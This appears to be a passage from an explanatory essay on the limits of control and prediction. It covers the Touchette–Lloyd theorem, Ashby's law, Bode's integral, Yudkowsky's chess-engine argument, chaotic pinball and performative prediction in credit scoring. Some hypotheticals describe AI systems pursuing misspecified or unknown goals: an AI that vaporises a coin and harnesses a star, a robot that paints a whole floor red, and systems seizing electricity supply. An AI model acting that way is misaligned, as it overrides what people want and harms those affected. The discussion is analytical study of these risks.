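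The words "from any starting distribution" matter. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four bins, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. Lever 1 moves a parcel from bin 1 or 2 into bin 1, but sends a parcel from bin 3 or 4 to one of the four bins at random. Lever 2 moves a parcel from bin 3 or 4 into bin 1, but sends a parcel from bin 1 or 2 to one of the four bins at random. A blind operator removes about 0.45 bits with either lever. An operator who knows which pair of bins holds the parcel has 1 bit of information. This operator can always move the parcel into bin 1, which removes all 2 bits, about 1.55 more than the blind operator removes. The theorem still holds, because a blind operator using lever 1 could remove a full bit if the parcel were equally likely to start in bin 1 or bin 2.

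In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd later gave a proof based on the same idea. After the sensor's reading, the controller takes a particular action, as a blind controller would, but on a narrower set of possible states. The action can remove at most ΔH_open from the entropy that remains after the reading, which averages H(X|C). Someone who knows the controller's setting therefore still has, on average, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open bits of uncertainty about the final state. Someone who doesn't know the setting is at least as uncertain, so H(X′) has the same lower bound. Subtracting that bound from H(X) gives the theorem.

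### Leaving or flipping one bit

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is a single bit and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Each action only rearranges the two states, so neither can reduce entropy by itself and ΔH_open is 0.

| Starting bit | Controller | Entropy before | Entropy after | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair | Perfect sensor, flips a 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
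| Fair | Sensor wrong 10% of the time, flips when it reads 1 | 1 | about 0.47 | about 0.53 |
| Known to be 0 | Always leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known to be 0 | Flips it at random, with even odds | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the faulty sensor, the bit ends at 1 whenever the reading is wrong. A bit that is 1 with probability 10% has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so an error rate of 10% eliminates almost half the benefit. A sensor that is wrong half the time removes no uncertainty. One that is always wrong removes as much as a perfect sensor, because the bit then always ends at 1.

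The last row of the table shows that acting without information can widen the range. Everyone could predict the bit before the controller acted, but afterwards nobody can without access to the source of randomness. The entropy is 1 bit whether the flips come from radioactive decay or from a computer's calculation, although only with decay would the result not be determined in advance.

A controller that turns a covered coin to heads removes uncertainty about how the coin will end up, but it doesn't necessarily rule out any outcome that was physically possible. Touchette and Lloyd deliberately let their probabilities cover noise, an unknown environment and sensitivity in a deterministic system. Their theorem therefore applies to the range of outcomes someone expects, and it applies to the range of physically possible outcomes only if the probabilities describe real chance.

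A reading reduces uncertainty only for those who know it, so observation alone is not enough. A sailor with a tide table can better predict the water level in a harbour, but a lock gate narrows the range of levels that occur there, which reduces uncertainty even for people who have never seen a tide table. Touchette and Lloyd's measure counts only reductions like the gate's.

### Systems that create their own uncertainty

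The single bit doesn't change until the controller acts, but many systems become less predictable if left alone. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, in which the number after x is rx(1 − x). When r is about 3.78, the sequence is chaotic, and small differences between starting values grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. Their controller could change r only slightly, but with a sensor it kept x close to a target of about 0.74. Without the sensor, its changes to r would only add another disturbance.

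Because errors grow by half at each step, the theorem implies that to hold x within a given interval, the controller needs a sensor that measures x about 1.5 times more finely than the interval's width. Touchette and Lloyd tested this limit on about 10,000 simulated sequences. A sensor that rounded its readings came close to the limit, while one with random noise did clearly worse. In one run they switched the controller off after 100 steps, and x immediately began to swing widely again. The narrowing lasted only as long as the intervention, as it did with the cooling from sprayed particles.

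The original theorem covers only one action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites analogous results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a version of the approach to reducing drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

### From low entropy to a goal

A controller can produce a predictable, low-entropy result and still fail, for example by driving every car into the same ditch. A 2026 extension of the theorem therefore replaces low entropy with closeness to a goal. The goal can itself be a spread of outcomes, as when a tax office wants its audits to be unpredictable.

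Suppose the one-bit controller's goal is 1 and it gains a third action, which resets the bit to 0. A blind controller can now remove all the entropy by resetting, so ΔH_open is at least 1 bit. The original theorem then sets no minimum on the information a successful controller needs, even though resetting never reaches the goal.

The extension instead measures how far a controller falls short of its goal. When the goal is a single outcome, the shortfall is −log₂(probability of reaching that outcome), averaged over starting states. The best blind controller flips the bit half the time, so it reaches 1 with 50% probability from either starting state and has a shortfall of 1 bit. According to the extension, a controller that never fails, and so has a shortfall of 0, needs at least as many bits of information as the best blind controller's shortfall, which is 1 bit here.

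A controller that sometimes fails can improve on the blind controller by more bits than its sensor provides. With the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller reaches the goal 90% of the time and has a shortfall of about 0.15 bits. This is 0.85 bits better than the blind controller, but the sensor provides only 0.53 bits of information. The extension allows for this with a correction term, which disappears when the controller never fails. An ordinary utility score would not work in place of the shortfall, because a blind controller that may start from the most favourable state, as in the definition of ΔH_open, can already achieve the largest possible gain, and information could add nothing.

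An agent also needs to know how the world responds to its actions. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions, in which every possible set of transition rules is equally likely beforehand. It proves that, for any non-constant reward, an optimal deterministic policy conveys exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those rules, or 20 bits with 10 states and 4 actions. This is the most such a policy could convey, because it specifies one of m actions for each of n states.

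*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to tasks with multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The better the agent performs and the more complex its goals, the more accurate that model must be. These results make it more plausible that a very capable AI system could steer towards chosen outcomes. But they concern what the agent has learned, and don't show that the future becomes easier for anyone else to predict.

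### Enough responses, soon enough

Information is of little use to a controller that has too few ways to act on it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes that matter, all on a logarithmic scale. K is buffering, which absorbs some disturbances without any active response, as insulation does in a house.

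Suppose that, for any given response, eight possible disturbances each lead to a different outcome. A regulator with two responses and no buffering cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four, because 3 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of response leaves 2 bits. It needs eight responses to reach a single outcome, which illustrates Ashby's claim that "only variety can destroy variety".

A regulator with eight responses may still choose the wrong one. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives cyberneticist Arvid Aulin's extension, which accounts for this: H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K. Rearranging the terms shows that the entropy removed, H(D) − H(E), is at most K plus the mutual information between disturbances and responses. This has the same form as the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, with the buffering term K in place of the best blind reduction.

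Ashby's law suggests two ways to make outcomes in a society more predictable. A regulator can respond differently to different people, which requires many responses and a lot of information, or the people can become more alike. For example, the work of an office with five standard replies becomes more predictable if applicants who used to make a hundred kinds of request learn to make only five. The office is no better at handling varied requests, and the applicants have fewer effective choices.

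A controller also has to respond in time. Feedback usually begins only after a disturbance has had some effect, and the American engineer Hendrik Bode published an equation in 1945 that shows the cost of this delay. Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. The sensitivity, |S(ω)|, is the factor by which feedback multiplies an oscillation of frequency ω, so feedback dampens the oscillation if the factor is below 1 and amplifies it if the factor is above 1. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, give the version for systems that change in discrete steps:

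(1/2π) ∫ log₂ |S(ω)| dω = Σ log₂ |pᵢ|

The integral covers all frequencies from −π to π. The sum on the right covers the system's unstable poles, which represent patterns of behaviour that would grow without feedback. If there are none, the right side is 0, and damping at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

For example, a controller that halves disturbances over half of the frequency range has to double them, on average, over the other half. If it halves them over 90% of the range, it has to multiply them by an average of 512 over the remaining 10%. These are geometric averages, since the equation adds logarithms. If the system contains a pattern that would double at every step, the right side of the equation becomes 1. A controller that halves disturbances over half the range then has to multiply them by an average of 8 over the other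 half.

Bode's equation applies only to a stable feedback loop with a single input, whose parts are linear and behave the same way at all times. The loop must also be rational, meaning that it can be described by a ratio of two polynomials, and strictly proper, which in discrete time means a delay of at least one step. Martins and colleagues show that a related limit holds more widely, for a linear system with any controller that acts only on information it has already received. Without advance information about the disturbance, no such controller can reduce the entropy rate of the signal left after correction below that of the disturbance. Advance information can relax this limit by at most the amount of information it carries.

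This is compatible with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. A sensor can help remove uncertainty already present in a system's state, but it cannot cancel a new shock before the shock has any effect. For example, a driver can steer around a pothole only if they see it before hitting it.

When the sensor and controller are far apart, the capacity of the channel between them also limits control. Martins and Dahleh show in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* that if a pattern doubles at every step, the channel needs a capacity of more than 1 bit per step just to keep the system stable. Only the remaining capacity can be used to dampen disturbances.

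Bode's equation describes a trade-off between fast and slow oscillations, not between common and rare events, so it doesn't imply that a society which suppresses small crises must eventually have a large one. It also holds only if the controller has no advance warning, and an AI system that forecasts electricity demand may have plenty. For social systems the trade-off is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to check whether software that smooths hourly swings in demand has made weekly ones larger.

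### What carries over to AI in society

The link between control and observation carries over best to AI systems. A government can reduce the spread of lorry speeds by fitting every lorry with the same limiter, which requires no information about traffic. To make journey times more predictable than any fixed rule could, an AI system needs information about where vehicles are. In general, the more a system narrows outcomes beyond what uniform rules could achieve, the more it must observe the people and machines it affects.

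However, the theorem gives only an upper limit. A system can gather much information and waste it, or use it to make outcomes more varied. Touchette and Lloyd mention controllers meant to increase entropy, for instance by mixing things together. Greater capability therefore narrows the range only if someone wants the outcome narrowed and the system pursues that aim.

The theorem also concerns a single chosen variable, and controlling it can make another less steady. A dam operator who holds the reservoir at a constant level has to release water as fast as it arrives, so the river below stays as irregular as it was before the dam. If the operator steadies the river instead, the reservoir's level will vary. Someone who measured only the steadied one would overestimate how much uncertainty the dam had removed.

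Smallpox vaccination removed large swings in deaths, and no physical law required some other social outcome to swing more in return. Touchette and Lloyd show that when a controller without a sensor reduces the entropy of a physical system, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. But at room temperature the minimum heat released is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is too little to affect politics or markets.

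The theorem also compares a system before and after an action, not with the baseline. An evaluator who made only this comparison would give too little credit to a controller that holds the logistic map within a fixed interval. The controller removes no entropy from one step to the next, but without it x would soon spread over most of its range. The evaluator might also credit a controller with bringing a marble to rest at the bottom of a bowl, where it would have settled anyway.

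Touchette and Lloyd's basic model uses the same finite list of possible states before and after the action. An industry that nobody had thought of would not be on that list, so the calculated entropy could fall while the world became harder to foresee. The theorem can therefore count against the weak version of action-induced indeterminacy in particular cases, but it cannot test the strong version.

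Touchette and Lloyd left systems with many interacting parts, and controllers that learn, to future work. Even two simple controllers can cancel each other out. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two controllers with perfect sensors each flip it if they read a 1. If both read the bit before either acts, a 0 stays at 0, while a 1 gets flipped twice and ends at 1 again. Either controller alone would have removed the full bit of uncertainty, but together they remove none.

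## Chess engines, pinball and the limits of prediction

A controller can make an outcome predictable even if its own behaviour is hard to predict. In the standard example, someone playing against a strong chess program cannot guess its next move but can be almost certain of losing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, draws a general claim from this, that people can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to distinguish their play, so he would make the same guess about the next move for either. He would still think Kasparov would probably win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will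 get there.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* restates the claim using the chess engine Stockfish 17. It adds that as AI systems get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach the outcomes they are steering toward. If so, greater capability widens the range of actions an observer expects and narrows the range of final outcomes.

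Suppose an engine makes 40 moves in a game, and each time an observer sees three moves that look equally good. The observer's uncertainty about the whole sequence is 40 × log₂ 3, or about 63 bits. If the engine has a 99% chance of winning, the uncertainty about whether it wins is only about 0.08 bits. The two figures are compatible because nearly all of the roughly 12 billion billion possible sequences end in a win.

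Both figures describe what someone expects. The uncertainty about the moves is epistemic because an engine running on a single processor thread can repeat its moves exactly, given the same position and settings, and anyone with a copy could run it to see them.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why being able to forecast each move isn't enough to forecast the result of a game. It compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but different expectations about the result. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a poor one.

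A reader of a LessWrong rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable total without any intelligence. A sequence of 100 coin flips has 100 bits of uncertainty, yet there is a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads. But coin flips don't correct for interference. If someone turns over ten tails, later flips will not make up for it, whereas a driver who meets a closed road will find another way to the airport. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares the driver to a thermostat. The room's temperature is predictable even though the times when the heating switches on are not, since they depend on the weather. On this reading, Yudkowsky's examples are ordinary cases of closed-loop control.

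### Optimisation in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives Yudkowsky's measure of how strongly an agent steers outcomes. The measure is −log₂ of the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent wants at least as much as the one it achieved. An agent that gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation.

The fraction depends on what would have happened without the agent, so the measure needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, which can represent what an observer expects if the agent does nothing.

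An agent can score highly without narrowing the range of futures. Suppose an outcome has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening in the baseline, so the uncertainty over whether it will happen is about 0.01 bits. An agent that brings it about half the time scores 10 bits with each success, but raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time lowers it to 0.08 bits, which is still above the baseline. As an agent pursuing an unlikely outcome becomes more capable, it can therefore first widen the range of futures and then narrow it.

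The measure also covers only what the agent cares about. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes agents as removing entropy from variables they care about and pushing it into others, such as waste heat. In Yudkowsky's example the waste is a single photon, a negligible amount. A reader's comment on it describes a worse case, an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. This AI can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a sphere around a star to power an endless search for proof that the coin is gone. The score reflects the coin's very predictable fate but leaves out what happens to the star, which would matter more to most people.

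### When the goal is unknown or the rivals are strong

The 99% figure depends on a large advantage. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%, a lead of 400 gives about 91%, and equal ratings give 50%. Ignoring draws, the uncertainty about the winner is 0.08 bits with an 800-point lead, 0.44 with a 400-point lead, and 1 with equal ratings. Extra resources can also offset skill. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that an engine trained to play with a handicap, such as missing both bishops and both knights, wins more often than not but is "not invincible".

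Skill can't be used to predict which of two equally strong chess engines will win. The result may still be predictable, because the best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers give them unbalanced openings. Many contests outside games have no equivalent of a draw. If eight equally capable AI systems competed for something only one could have, an observer would face 3 bits of uncertainty about the winner, and making all eight more capable wouldn't reduce it. The systems might also settle on a compromise that none of them had aimed for. A single dominant power would remove this source of uncertainty, but the observer would still need to know its goals.

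Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. Without that knowledge, greater capability makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose an AI system has one of eight goals, each equally likely as far as anyone knows, and each would lead to a different world. If the system is too weak to achieve any of them, people can expect the world to continue much as it would have without the system. If it is strong enough to achieve whichever goal it has, they face 3 bits of uncertainty about which world will result. Training may already have settled the system's goal, in which case this uncertainty is also epistemic, and studying the system might reduce it.

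In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that an observer use some of the evidence to infer what an agent wants and some to infer how powerful it is, then test both inferences by predicting what happens next. The inferences are worthwhile only if they improve the predictions enough to justify the added assumptions.

An observer who never learns an AI system's goal may still be able to predict some of the means. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, if all eight goals required a great deal of electricity, people could expect the AI system to try to secure a supply. Unlike in the chess example, an observer here can predict the moves better than the result.

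Chess also has closed rules. The possible results are a win, a loss or a draw, and a move matters only through its effect on the game. Outside chess, it also matters how a goal is reached. A driver's choice of streets may not matter to a passenger in a hurry, but it matters to a child playing in one of them. Someone can confidently predict that an AI system will cure a disease without knowing whom it will experiment on or what it will spend. Some of the 63 bits that an observer of a chess game can ignore would then concern things that people care about. A capable agent is also more likely than a weak one to find results that nobody has listed.

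### Why nobody can predict a long game of pinball

Physics may also limit an agent's skill. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) argues that chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, limits what any intelligence can predict. Heninger's simplified game has three discs in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 cm. The gap L between any two discs is at least 5 cm. There is no friction, and the ball bounces perfectly.

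If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and the two paths then spread apart until the next disc. After each bounce, the error in the ball's position is at least 2L/R times what it was before. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so after N bounces:

error ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error

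An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Heninger adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty relations rule out a much more precise launch. On the common reading of quantum physics, the ball's later path is therefore indeterminate, not just unknown, when the ball leaves the launcher.

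Better instruments extend the prediction only slightly. A player who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm. Since 5¹³ is about 1.2 billion, measuring a billion times more precisely would add only about 13 bounces, and would require measuring to a thousandth of the width of an atom. The average motion may stay predictable for longer than the exact path. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, notes that people can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system's motion.

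*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind would also show that humans can't plan. To show that AI systems could do little better than people, someone would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that chaos will keep AI systems weak, but it doesn't make a pinball's thirteenth bounce any easier to predict.

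### Nudging the ball

Heninger points out that professional players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns the ball, and repeat. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a critical commenter takes this as proof that a limit on prediction isn't a limit on skill. The commenter argues that fast reactions, accurate predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors hold extremely chaotic plasma in place with very fast but not very clever control systems. A pendulum can balance upside down without a sensor if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

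In pinball, an agent that can act repeatedly needs far less precision than one that acts only once. Suppose an agent can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre before the next nudge, so the agent never has to look more than one bounce ahead. It needs about log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits of new information per bounce, or 232 bits over 100 bounces. An agent that could only launch the ball would need all of that information at the start. It would have to set the ball's starting position about 10⁷⁰ times more precisely than it wanted to control the final position.

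Physicists have studied this kind of control since 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for it. A chaotic system typically has many paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but small errors grow and soon push the system off them. The controller waits until the system passes close to one of these paths, then makes adjustments to keep it there. Tiny adjustments are enough because the system is so sensitive to them. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation of the logistic map, a similar controller held a chaotic sequence near its target.

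This doesn't help an agent that can act only once, as in Heninger's game. Someone who releases a new insect on a continent is in much the same position, because no one can follow each insect and correct its course. Delay is nearly as bad, because if the agent misses one bounce, the error grows 25-fold before the next nudge, and after a few misses a small nudge can no longer bring the ball back. Nudges also fail if they are weaker than the disturbances, or if another agent is nudging the ball towards a different target.

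An agent that can't control a chaotic process may still be able to control its effects. The same LessWrong comment suggests that a government unable to steer hurricanes could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people build houses on the coast. That would narrow the range of damage without improving storm forecasts.

### Intelligence and predictability

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about predicting intelligent systems. In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, they suspect a trade-off between how intelligent a system is and how predictable it is. If a much less intelligent system could easily predict what an AI would do, they reason, the AI would not be so intelligent after all. They present a more specific argument about safety:

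1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before going through it.
2. If a simple method could predict with certainty whether an AI system will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply that method to itself.
3. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the first step, so no such method can exist.

A chess engine can't determine which move it will choose until it has searched, but its programmers can be certain that the move will be legal, because the program considers only legal moves. The argument's first step is therefore plausible for the choice itself but false for a property that all the options share, and a guarantee of safety needs only such a property.

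Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that programmers wrote the rules of chess into the engine, while developers train modern AI systems and don't know exactly what they have learned. They accept that knowing a built-in goal would solve the problem, but call such goals a "technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a maze. Once it has access to paint, it might turn the whole floor red, because it actually learned to prefer red ground. This is a serious objection to using chess as a model for AI, but it concerns how people currently build AI systems and doesn't establish a trade-off inherent to intelligence.

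Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions. For example, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. They respond that when the stakes are this high, a probability is acceptable only with a provable margin of error. Chess players can at least estimate the margin from thousands of earlier games, but no such record exists for the first deployment of a new kind of AI system.

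Even for individual moves, the trade-off doesn't always hold. Suppose a position has thirty legal moves and only one is good. A beginner might play any of the thirty, which leaves an observer with up to 4.9 bits of uncertainty. A champion will almost certainly play the good one, so an observer who can find it will find the champion easier to predict. Arbital likewise accepts that unpredictability can break down in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. How hard an agent is to predict depends on the gap in ability between it and the observer, so an AI system could become harder for its users to predict while remaining fairly predictable to another system of similar ability.

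## Credit-scoring models that change the borrowers they predict

A bank's prediction about a borrower often affects whether the borrower defaults. If the bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the predicted outcome.

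Unlike the bank's self-fulfilling prediction, some predictions are self-negating, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other routes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes borrowers who change their financial details to game a credit-scoring model until it no longer works.

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount how Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and a graph shows the outcome each forecast would cause. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal where outcome and forecast are equal, and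 the forecast at that point, called a fixed point, comes true. This proves that a correct public forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will find it.

### A bank that retrains every year

A simple loop shows when a forecaster will arrive there. The loop and the calculations based on it are worked out here for illustration and don't come from the literature. Each year a bank predicts how many of every 1,000 borrowers will default. Ten would default whatever the bank predicted, and the interest rates it sets cause g further defaults for each one it predicts:

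defaults = 10 + g × predicted defaults

At the end of the year the bank retrains its model on the latest data, so this year's defaults become next year's prediction. The number g is the gain of the loop.

If g is 0.5, the fixed point is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Suppose two such banks in separate towns start with predictions of 16 and 24, which are 8 apart. A year later their predictions are 18 and 22, and after ten years they are 0.008 apart and very close to 20. If g is 1.2, the same starting predictions grow to about 359 and 408 after ten years, or about 50 apart. The fixed point is then −50, an impossible number of defaults, and both predictions move further from it every year.

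This growth can't continue forever. If no interest rate could make more than 400 of every 1,000 borrowers default, both banks would reach that limit by the eleventh year and stay there. A gain above 1 would then make the two towns more different for most of a decade before leaving both with the same very high default rate.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single number with a whole distribution. They write D(θ) for the distribution of borrowers' details and outcomes that results when a bank uses a model with parameters θ. The bank measures errors with a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

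- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_S), the data that θ_S itself causes.
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the other model would cause.

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the bank never sees data that contradict its model, even if a very different model would do better.

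Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example also applies to credit. Suppose 60% of a high-risk group and 40% of a low-risk group would default if scores had no effect. Each percentage point by which the bank's prediction for a group differs from 50% moves that group's true default rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts that 62.5% of the high-risk group will default, and 62.5% do. The optimal model predicts about 66.7%, although only about 63.3% will default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower because it moves both groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to cause more defaults among high-risk borrowers.

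A stable model can also be much worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model find the model with the highest loss of any.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the distributions they cause differ by at most ε times that amount. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
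- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how much its slope can change when the data or the model changes slightly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop's gain. In the bank's loop, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is |g|, so the condition requires g to be between −1 and 1. The condition is tight because, for any γ and β, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case where ε is at least γ/β and retraining never settles.

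They also simulated credit scoring with data from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, on 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The simulated borrowers could change three of their ten recorded details: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. After each retraining, they adjusted these details to lower their predicted risk, though larger changes were harder to make. The easier the changes were, the larger ε was. When ε was small, the model settled within a few rounds of retraining. When ε was large, the model didn't settle, and in a version of the simulation with only two details it swung back and forth.

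The theorem requires ε to be less than γ/β, which was at most about 0.027 in this experiment. Only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01, met this condition. Retraining also settled at larger values, so the condition was far stricter than necessary in this case.

The simulation provides little evidence about real lending, however. The borrowers' details were real, but the researchers chose the rule for how borrowers would react, so the experiment doesn't estimate how sensitive any actual credit market is. The reactions also changed only what the bank saw, not whether anyone defaulted, so the experiment tests gaming rather than interest rates that push people into default.

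Later work extends the theory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm converges to stability if it has sublinear regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks towards zero. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds that retraining works well in a simple case where the model shifts only the average of the data. If the model also changes the spread, retraining settles on a suboptimal model, and with limited data it may not settle at all. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that a model's existing users may confirm its predictions while the wider population contradicts them. They find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

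*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even when feedback is very strong. The proof assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, like the ten unavoidable defaults in the bank's loop. The bank also has to use regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of δ, the next prediction is (10 + g × last prediction) / (1 + δ), which lowers the gain from g to g / (1 + δ). At g = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the gain to 0.8, and the prediction settles at about 33.

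However, a prediction of 33 would cause about 50 defaults. The bank's forecast would be stable but much too low, and each year's data would show the error. Fifty defaults is still far better than 400, so a biased forecast can sometimes keep a loop under control when trying to match the latest data would not. If the bank scored many kinds of borrower and g was the same for all of them, the scores would also stay in the right proportion to each other.

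Hardt also proves that three successive predictions are enough to work out the gain. If a bank that uses no penalty predicts 12, then 16, then 18, the second change is half the first, so g is 0.5. The bank could then calculate the fixed point of 20 without waiting to reach it. This method fails if borrowers' reactions or the wider economy change from year to year.

### Adding a shock every year

In practice, defaults also depend on layoffs, illness and other events that the bank did not cause. Suppose an independent shock with an average of zero and a variance of s² adds to or subtracts from the number of defaults each year. The variance of defaults is then g² times the previous year's variance, plus s². In the long run it settles at a value V that no longer changes, so V = g²V + s², which gives:

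V = s² / (1 − g²)

| Gain g | Fixed point | Gap after ten years between banks that start 8 apart, without shocks | Long-run variance as a multiple of s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.008 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | −50, but the loop moves away from it | about 50 | no limit unless defaults have a ceiling |

In a stable loop, the influence of the starting point therefore fades, but the loop still amplifies shocks. The row for a gain of 0 is the baseline, in which predictions have no effect on borrowers. A gain of 0.9 adds about 1.2 bits to the long-run entropy relative to that baseline if the shocks follow a normal distribution. Proofs that retraining converges concern the influence of the starting point, so a bank could correctly call its loop stable even if defaults varied much more than they would without the model.

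How much wider the range is depends on how far ahead someone looks. For an observer who knows this year's prediction and the gain, this year's defaults have a variance of s², whatever the gain. At a gain of 0.9, the variance for defaults a year later is 1.81 times s². A bank that checked its forecasts only one year ahead would not notice that its model had made defaults in later years harder to predict.

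Self-negating predictions don't always avoid this problem. If g is −0.5, perhaps because the bank offers help to borrowers when it expects many defaults, the long-run variance is again 1.3 times s², because the bank is reacting to last year's shock, which has already passed. If shocks tend to last, with a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, the same response roughly halves the variance. This agrees with the limits on delayed feedback in control theory.

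Similar feedback also occurs when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote, and when AI systems speed up AI research.

### The power to steer

The gain depends partly on how much influence the predictor has. Morgenstern had already seen that a monopoly's forecast would affect the economy more than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this idea into a measure of how far a firm can steer the people it makes predictions about:

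P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

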